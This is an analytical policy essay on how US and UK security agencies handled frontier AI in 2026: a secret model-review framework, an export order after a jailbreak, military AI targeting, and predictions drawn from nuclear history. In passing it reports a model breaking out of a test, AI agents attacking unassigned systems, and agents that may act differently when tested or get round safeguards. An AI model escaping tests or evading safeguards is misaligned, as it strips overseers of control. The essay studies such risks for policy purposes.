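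Three days later Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI. It tells military and intelligence agencies to adopt the newest models "without delay", and to make sure no company can, without the government's approval, switch off, weaken or materially change a system they depend on. This protects troops from losing a tool during an operation, but it also means a company that discovered a dangerous fault in its model could not withdraw the model from military use on its own.

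Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, as far as the law permits. They can make exceptions for up to a year, and they report these exceptions to two White House advisers. The memorandum does not require any report to Congress. Part of it is in a classified annex. The memorandum also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and its accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI, such as removing people from decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

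Klare reads the June directives as a turn towards caution, and parts of the memorandum support this. It bans unlawful surveillance, requires "rigorous" testing and gives the NSA and the director of national intelligence 120 days to propose standard test methods. But all of these checks are inside the executive branch, and the people who run them work for the officials Trump told to move quickly.

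The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires senior officials to review such weapons and commanders to keep "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Hegseth in a letter how he would limit the risks of a quick rewrite, especially if it shortened testing (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop noted in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) that the Pentagon has revealed little about which weapons have gone through review, so outsiders can hardly tell how well the reviews work.

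### Nineteen days without two models

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newer Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. If a user asked for something dangerous, either an older model answered or the user got no answer, according to what the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) told its clients. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order came after someone discovered a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, according to Security Affairs' *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*.

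Anthropic could not check the nationality of all its users, so it had to shut the models down for everyone. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein objected that the government had great power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it, according to Small Wars Journal's summary of his argument, *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Export controls were also poorly suited to the problem, because they apply only to foreigners and a jailbreak is just as dangerous when an American criminal uses it. The order cut off close allies too, including Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models at the time.

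Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it gave the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary AI framework on 1 August and decided not to publish it, as Axios reported in *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Officials went through it with invited companies three days later. The Morning Dispatch's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies allowed to see it.

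Some of the contents leaked. During the 30 days, the company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log everyone who did. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which companies run on their own computers, and does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Leaving out open models, which anyone can download, is a large gap because nobody can recall copies of them, whereas a company can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June.

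The campaign group Protect Democracy sued in September to learn which companies were taking part in the framework and what its legal basis was. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for the group that officials were now choosing which companies could release products, with no oversight from Congress. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release anything about the framework.

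Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a research group close to the Democrats, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing. No single step created a licence, but officials now in effect set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have a model. The export order showed every company what could happen if the government disliked a release. Conner adds that officials could secretly give one political party early access and refuse the other. In *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

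A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation (2026), which is well to the right of Conner's group, predicted the same outcome when Trump signed the order, and by late June judged that the prediction had come true. Just Security had expected the courts to block any compulsory scheme without a legal basis. That may be true, but courts can only do so after someone sues. OpenAI agreed to wait, and Anthropic had its models back in 19 days, while Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit over encryption exports took about four years to reach an appeals ruling.

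I think Conner is right about the effect, but "licensing" may be too generous a word, because a normal licensing law would tell a company what standard to meet and how to appeal. The need for some kind of review is much less controversial. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* concedes that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

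*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, describes these events as the securitisation of advanced AI. They only partly fit securitisation theory, because officials moved a question out of ordinary politics but did so quietly, while denying that they were creating new powers. The closer precedent is cryptography in the 1970s, when the government also applied existing controls to outsiders and exempted its own work.

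### Agents, drones and targets

While officials were reviewing companies' models, the armed services were planning to use similar ones as weapons. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents in which Army Cyber Command told possible contractors that it wants AI agents that can move through an adversary's computer systems and disable targets on their own. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, called the idea "incredibly dangerous" because AI agents have already attacked systems that nobody told them to attack. The programme is at an early stage. Under the 2018 law on military hacking, such attacks would probably not need a presidential finding.

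Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer. Vincent obtained a memo, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), that set deadlines of 7 January for sending Trump a choice of commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. Creating such a command requires a law, but according to the memo, the secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress did not pass one.

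The best-known military use of AI so far is Maven, a system from the company Palantir that picks out possible targets from drone video and other intelligence. The US military was still using Claude inside Maven when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, just after Hegseth's clash with Anthropic, according to a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Newsweek reported in November that Maven had helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. If a hypothetical 20 teams had shared the work around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target.

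One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. American officials quoted in the press blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir had replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

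These accounts do not necessarily conflict. If the intelligence was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and still suggested the school as a target, and a person with little time could have approved it. The Pentagon could settle much of this by publishing its investigation, but it had not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

A group of senators wrote to Hegseth about the strike on 11 March, but no published American rule appears to have changed because of it. The rewrite of Directive 3000.09 concerns weapons that choose targets themselves, but a person reportedly chose the target at Minab. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants a law that gives a human operator at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon kills, with exceptions for urgent defence. That might be enough time to notice that a weapon is aiming at a bus, but not to discover that a file on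 a building is out of date.

### The testing institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. That June the United States renamed its own, which is part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Congressional Research Service observes a broader shift in American policy, from concern about whether AI shares human values to concern about threats such as cyberattacks.

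The British institute tests whether models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether the models could escape human control. The American centre focuses on cyber, biological and chemical risks, but also examines foreign models, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Neither can force a company to hand over a model.

Both institutes work with defence and intelligence agencies, but neither has authority to inspect how those agencies use AI. If Army Cyber Command built its agents from a commercial model, the American centre might have tested the original model but would have no right to test the resulting weapon. The EU's AI Act, the most extensive AI law so far, leaves a similar gap because it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

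### What Congress has proposed

The most detailed American proposal on military AI is in the Senate's draft of the annual defense act, which the Armed Services Committee approved in June. Liang reports that it would make the reviews under Directive 3000.09 a legal requirement, so that a defense secretary acting alone could no longer drop them. Operators would have to be able to stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which Hegseth's January strategy did not require.

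The draft bill would forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration wants to cut by two-thirds. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress was still weighing changes to the bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun.

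Other proposals concern planning for much more capable AI. The previous year's defence act already required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by April 2026. In June Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed going further, with an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to prepare for AI as good as human experts in a wide range of fields. Under Harrigan's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), Pentagon staff would run war games about AI crises, write plans for working with AI companies and data centres during a crisis, and report every year to the armed services committees.

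The specialists surveyed that summer complained that there was no procedure for acting on a warning sign, and such plans would help to provide one. But most of the amendment is about China. It would set up a team to track Chinese programmes, fund countermeasures against enemy AI and have the Pentagon study whether to build such a system itself in secret. It covers problems with controlling AI mainly in its provisions on training senior officers and on staff qualifications. Harrigan submitted the text to the committee that decides which amendments reach the House floor, so it was a request for a vote rather than a policy.

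### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made one clear written statement on military AI. In November 2024, after Presidents Biden and Xi met in Peru, both governments published accounts of the meeting affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement does not provide for inspections or cover other weapons.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel would serve much the same purpose as the crisis hotlines that Metreweli asked for in December. It will be useful only if both governments staff it and are willing to admit embarrassing failures.

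The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported in December that China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Without a text, neither government has to explain whether an officer who approves a target every few minutes counts as taking part in the decision.

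## What does the record predict for AI that acts on its own?

By December 2026, American and British officials had warned publicly that AI systems might escape human control, but neither country had a national law on the subject. If the four propositions drawn from earlier technologies also hold for AI, five things should happen next. For each prediction, the table gives a deadline and an observation that would refute it.

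| Prediction | What would refute it | Deadline | Chance it survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments will regulate misuse of AI by rivals before loss of control | Congress or Parliament makes developers guard against loss of control before misuse, or in the same law | End of 2028 | 50 per cent |
| Rules will bind companies and foreigners before they bind agencies | Congress limits agencies' own use of AI before it limits developers | End of 2027 | 55 per cent |
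| Agencies will keep using AI systems they warn about | An American or British agency publicly stops using a system for six months because of how it behaved | End of 2027 | 90 per cent |
| A visible incident will move policy more than a written warning | A year after OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken out of a test, neither country has a binding national rule on such escapes | 21 July 2027 | 30 per cent |
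| Safety work will lag unless a separate, funded body can say no | Congress's auditors find that most of the Pentagon's AI systems met a fixed safety standard, though no separate body could block them | End of 2028 | 90 per cent |

The percentages are judgements rather than calculations. A rule counts as binding only if someone can face a penalty for breaking it.

### Misuse first, and outsiders first

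Nuclear weapons are the best precedent for expecting rules on misuse to come before rules on accidents. President Kennedy ordered locks against unauthorised use in 1962, and the Pentagon adopted a common standard for accidents in 1968. In biology, accidents came first: the NIH wrote rules for recombinant DNA in 1976, mainly to prevent them, and Congress did not restrict shipments of dangerous germs until 1996. The order may have differed because the Pentagon was in charge of nuclear weapons and health officials were in charge of biology. AI currently looks more like the nuclear case, because President Trump's order of June 2026 lets the NSA decide which AI models need review, using tests of their hacking ability.

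California has already broken the pattern. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. It counts among those risks a model that evades its developer's control and one that helps someone make biological weapons. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers both dangers. Neither California nor the EU runs a spy agency like the NSA, which fits the idea that the order depends on who is in charge. But Congress or Parliament could easily copy them, and a law from either that covered both dangers at once would refute the prediction.

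The second prediction could prove wrong within weeks. The Senate's draft of the annual defence act would make the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. If that clause stays in the final act, Congress will have limited an agency's use of AI before limiting any developer's. The prediction rests mostly on the history of cryptography, where the government restricted outside researchers in the 1970s and left the NSA alone. In June 2026 the Commerce Department likewise used export controls to block foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models.

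However, agencies sometimes get rules before companies do. The process for software flaws has bound agencies since 2010, and no general equivalent binds American companies. President Biden's 2024 memorandum listed uses of AI that agencies had to avoid. In both cases the executive branch wrote the rules for itself and could rewrite them, as Trump did with Biden's, so only acts of Congress count in this test. If Congress limits neither agencies nor developers by the end of 2027, the prediction will be neither supported nor refuted.

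### Warnings, incidents and refusals

The third prediction is very likely to hold, but it is also the least informative, because most people who warn about a useful technology go on using it. The NSA, for instance, kept using EternalBlue while its officials debated the danger. In an October 2025 speech, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, warned about autonomous AI systems but also said that British security services used AI to make their work more effective (Insurance Journal, 2025).

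American officials have been even less consistent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) quotes Jane Rathbun, the US Navy's chief information officer, who said that commercial AI models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the whole department to start using new models within 30 days of their release.

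Agencies have occasionally stopped using something dangerous. In 1962 officials put one type of nuclear bomb into storage until Sandia's engineers could fix a safety component. An agency might do the same with an AI system today, and if it told no one, outsiders would not know that the prediction had failed.

Incidents have generally moved governments to act faster than memoranda have. Congress acted within a year of the mail-order plague case, but the Pentagon left the older nuclear missile on alert for 16 years after Glenn Fowler's letter. The jailbreak of Fable 5 led to an export order within days. But the bombing of the school at Minab, in which AI may have played a part, does not seem to have changed any published American rule.

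The test in the table allows a warning and an incident the same amount of time to lead to a binding national rule. McCallum's speech had led to none after a year, so OpenAI's disclosure of July 2026 also gets a year. It will probably not lead to one either, because a break-in at another company is less frightening than anthrax in the post. There may be other chances to test the prediction. *MI5 opens an AI threat centre as OpenAI tells MPs more may come* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI told British MPs that more incidents involving rogue AI might come to light.

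The last prediction is based mainly on Sandia's record. Sandia could refuse approval only for new nuclear weapons, and those became safe much sooner than the old ones. Allen and Chan's comparison also supports the prediction. With military AI, the Pentagon is instead making tests easier to waive, and the administration wants to cut the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office.

The companies' own restraint is the best evidence against this prediction. Anthropic limited access to Mythos and built extra safeguards into Fable 5 before any regulator told it to. But a company can withhold only its own product, and the Pentagon can buy from a competitor with fewer scruples.

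### Britain's early warning

McCallum's 2025 speech is the strongest evidence against the historical pattern. In the earlier cases, scientists raised the alarm about recombinant DNA and engineers about shared computers, while officials who worried about nuclear accidents mostly wrote to one another. McCallum, who ran a security agency, spoke publicly nine months before OpenAI's disclosure. According to The Independent, he said that it would be "reckless" to ignore AI's potential to cause harm and that British spies had begun work on the problem.

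He went further on 13 October 2026 and called AI a risk in itself, according to Al-Monitor's *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). He said people had no experience of facing "an actor which is smarter than we are". Most of the AI dangers he listed still concerned misuse, and his greatest worry was terrorists developing biological weapons.

These speeches are evidence against the idea that security agencies worry only about enemies. But MI5 had little to lose by giving them. It does not build advanced AI, so the warning threatened none of its own programmes and could bring it a new duty, much as Allison's theory would suggest. A similar speech from Hegseth, who has ordered AI for the whole Pentagon, would be much stronger evidence.

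McCallum's warnings have so far led to a new office but no new powers. The AI Threat Assessment Centre, which he announced in the 2026 speech, is part of MI5 and draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the National Crime Agency and the NCSC. Its job is to "separate the bluster from the realities", as Constantin reports, rather than to inspect models or delay their release. MI5 already had similar centres for terrorism and for threats from other states.

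McCallum said the centre would give the government "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views. This could stop ministers from choosing whichever estimate suits them, but it could also hide useful disagreement. In October 2002 the American agencies agreed on a single account of Iraq's biological weapons that turned out to be wrong.

Other British leaders have also responded to AI in ways that don't compel companies to do anything. In the first week of December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI could advance beyond human control and called for urgent safeguards, while King Charles brought executives together to announce principles for developing it responsibly. According to Gulf News' *Could AI escape human control?*, Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek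 an agreement on "AI for Good". A bill with penalties would be better evidence that the warnings had changed policy.

### Where the comparison breaks

John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, responded to Metreweli's speech the same day, saying that AI was "like any technology" and that people needed to make sure it was "being properly directed for the right things". That is a reasonable view of a hydrogen bomb, which is dangerous when someone uses it or has an accident with it. It fits an AI agent less well, because an agent can work out steps that nobody gave it, and some of those steps may get around a safeguard. Germs are the closest precedent because they can spread without anyone's help, but they don't behave differently because they are in a test, as an AI agent may.

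This makes backup safeguards less reliable. The one-in-a-million figure for Sandia's paired switches depended on the switches failing independently. Suppose two software barriers each stop an AI agent 999 times in 1,000, but half of the attempts that defeat one barrier also defeat the other. Both would then fail once in 2,000 attempts, 500 times as often as if they failed independently.

Governments owned the nuclear weapons laboratories, and in the 1970s the NSA knew more about codes than the professors it wanted to restrain. Today private companies build the most capable AI and often understand its dangers first. OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about the weaknesses in encryption that prompted the NSA's warning of December 2026. Metreweli said that MI6's work "with the labs" gives it an unusual and privileged view. But MI6 then gets some of its knowledge from companies that would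 have to obey any new rules, and an agency that needs their cooperation may be slower to ask for those rules. That could make the second prediction less likely.

AI also changes faster. Developers now replace their best models within months, so a rule that takes 21 years, as the one for shared computers did, could arrive long after the model that prompted it has gone out of use. The record is therefore a better guide to the order of future rules than to their dates, so the deadlines in the table are the least certain part of the predictions.

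A loss of control may also be hard to detect. WannaCry displayed a ransom demand on the victim's screen, but an AI system that had copied itself to another computer might leave no obvious trace. If the most capable systems are also the best at avoiding detection, governments that wait for an incident will learn mainly from incidents involving less capable systems.

Even an incident that everyone notices could mislead officials. Metreweli warned that it can be hard to know how to respond to hostile acts short of war because there are no established norms for them, and that autonomous tools could add "unprecedented danger". If an AI agent acted without orders, its victim might well blame a foreign government. Officials would then treat a loss of control as an enemy attack, and might write rules for the wrong problem.

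### What the nuclear comparison is good for

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Between them, they cover the first years of nuclear technology, the strategies of rival states, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Most of these also point out the limits of this model, since software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies play a larger part in AI, and governments have not agreed on how dangerous AI is.

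Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where the technologies differ, because it provides ideas such as deterrence, shows which policies have failed and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. After the Second World War, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz discusses, write that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. They conclude that rivals will not accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

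Despite heavy security, Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Toby Ord, whose work Hatz also reviews, concludes from this that if a laboratory relies on secrecy to keep its rivals behind and puts off safety research until just before it builds a very powerful AI system, it will probably have little time left for that research.

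These warnings are sensible, but Hatz defends the comparison by saying that similarities teach one lesson and differences teach another, and by that reasoning almost nothing could count against using it. Hatz also excluded works that did not examine nuclear history closely or make recommendations, which probably left out some people who think the comparison is a waste of time. Hatz does acknowledge that nuclear history is a single case, and that nobody can rerun it to see what else might have happened.

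The five predictions assume only that the NSA, the Pentagon and the White House will go on behaving much as they have before, which could be true even if AI has little in common with uranium. The assumption is most doubtful where AI changes the agencies' position, for instance by making them depend on a few companies for expertise.

### Does the race lower safety standards?

Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argue that talk of an arms race is making military AI less safe. They contrast such talk with the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

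Nobody has agreed on such a limit for AI. Khlaaf and West say that companies and AI safety groups have supplied their own ideas of acceptable risk, and have used a supposed race with China and speculative "existential" dangers to justify adopting AI quickly. They also object to how these groups use engineering terms. A safety case is normally an evidence-backed argument that a particular system is safe enough for a specific job. AI developers often test a model's general abilities instead, which is like certifying every kind of vehicle with one test. Khlaaf and West make the same criticism of Britain's AI Security Institute and of Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that studied how to evaluate AI models for military use.

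Traditional standards require much more specific evidence. One common scale has four levels. At the second, a safety system must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed, and at the fourth, less than once in 10,000. Testers must run enough trials that a system too unreliable to qualify would be unlikely to pass them all by luck. A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a roughly 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 independent trials without a failure. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be equally confident about the fourth level.

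A laboratory could run 1,000 automated trials a day and finish within Hegseth's 30-day limit. But the trials would have to resemble real use, which is difficult for a system that helps choose targets in war. A new model would also need new trials.

Events since the paper appeared in April 2025 support its criticism of racing. Hegseth's strategy openly put speed ahead of caution. Hatz's review also describes Stafford and colleagues' model of competition, in which spending on safety can increase overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

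The evidence is much weaker against people who worry about loss of control. Hegseth justified speed by the need to beat rivals, without appealing to existential danger. Metreweli and McCallum, who do worry about AI escaping control, have asked for independent testing and set up an office to assess the threat. The paper also treats danger from a model's own behaviour as speculative, a view that became harder to defend after OpenAI disclosed that a model had broken out of a test. Khlaaf and West define safety as preventing a system from harming its surroundings. By that definition the escape was a safety failure, and testing a model's general abilities is one way to find out whether it could happen again.

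Khlaaf and West also describe the Cold War too favorably. Starr's ideas fit civilian nuclear power better than nuclear weapons. The Pentagon set its own accident standard for nuclear weapons in 1968 and exempted the ones it already had. That record would have given Khlaaf and West a better argument, because it shows that officials competing with a rival may tolerate risks they would not accept in a new design.

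### Could anyone else do the job?

Others argue that security agencies must lead because only they have the access and authority to deal with dangerous AI. They can use secret intelligence, test models on classified networks and sometimes learn what a foreign laboratory is building. Metreweli made part of this case in Doha when she said that "a model released anywhere can pose a risk everywhere".

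The argument is strong for foreign laboratories, which civilian testers can't enter without permission, but much weaker for American ones. NIST and Britain's AI Security Institute both had access to new American models before the June orders, and the Commerce Department, which issued the export order, is not an intelligence agency. The intelligence agencies could also pass what they learn about foreign models to a civilian body that has cleared staff and, unlike the NSA, no interest in using the same models for spying.

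The NIH managed the early risks of recombinant DNA without intelligence powers, because most of the scientists needed its grants. The leading AI companies don't depend on research grants, so a civilian body would need a law that let it refuse or delay a release.
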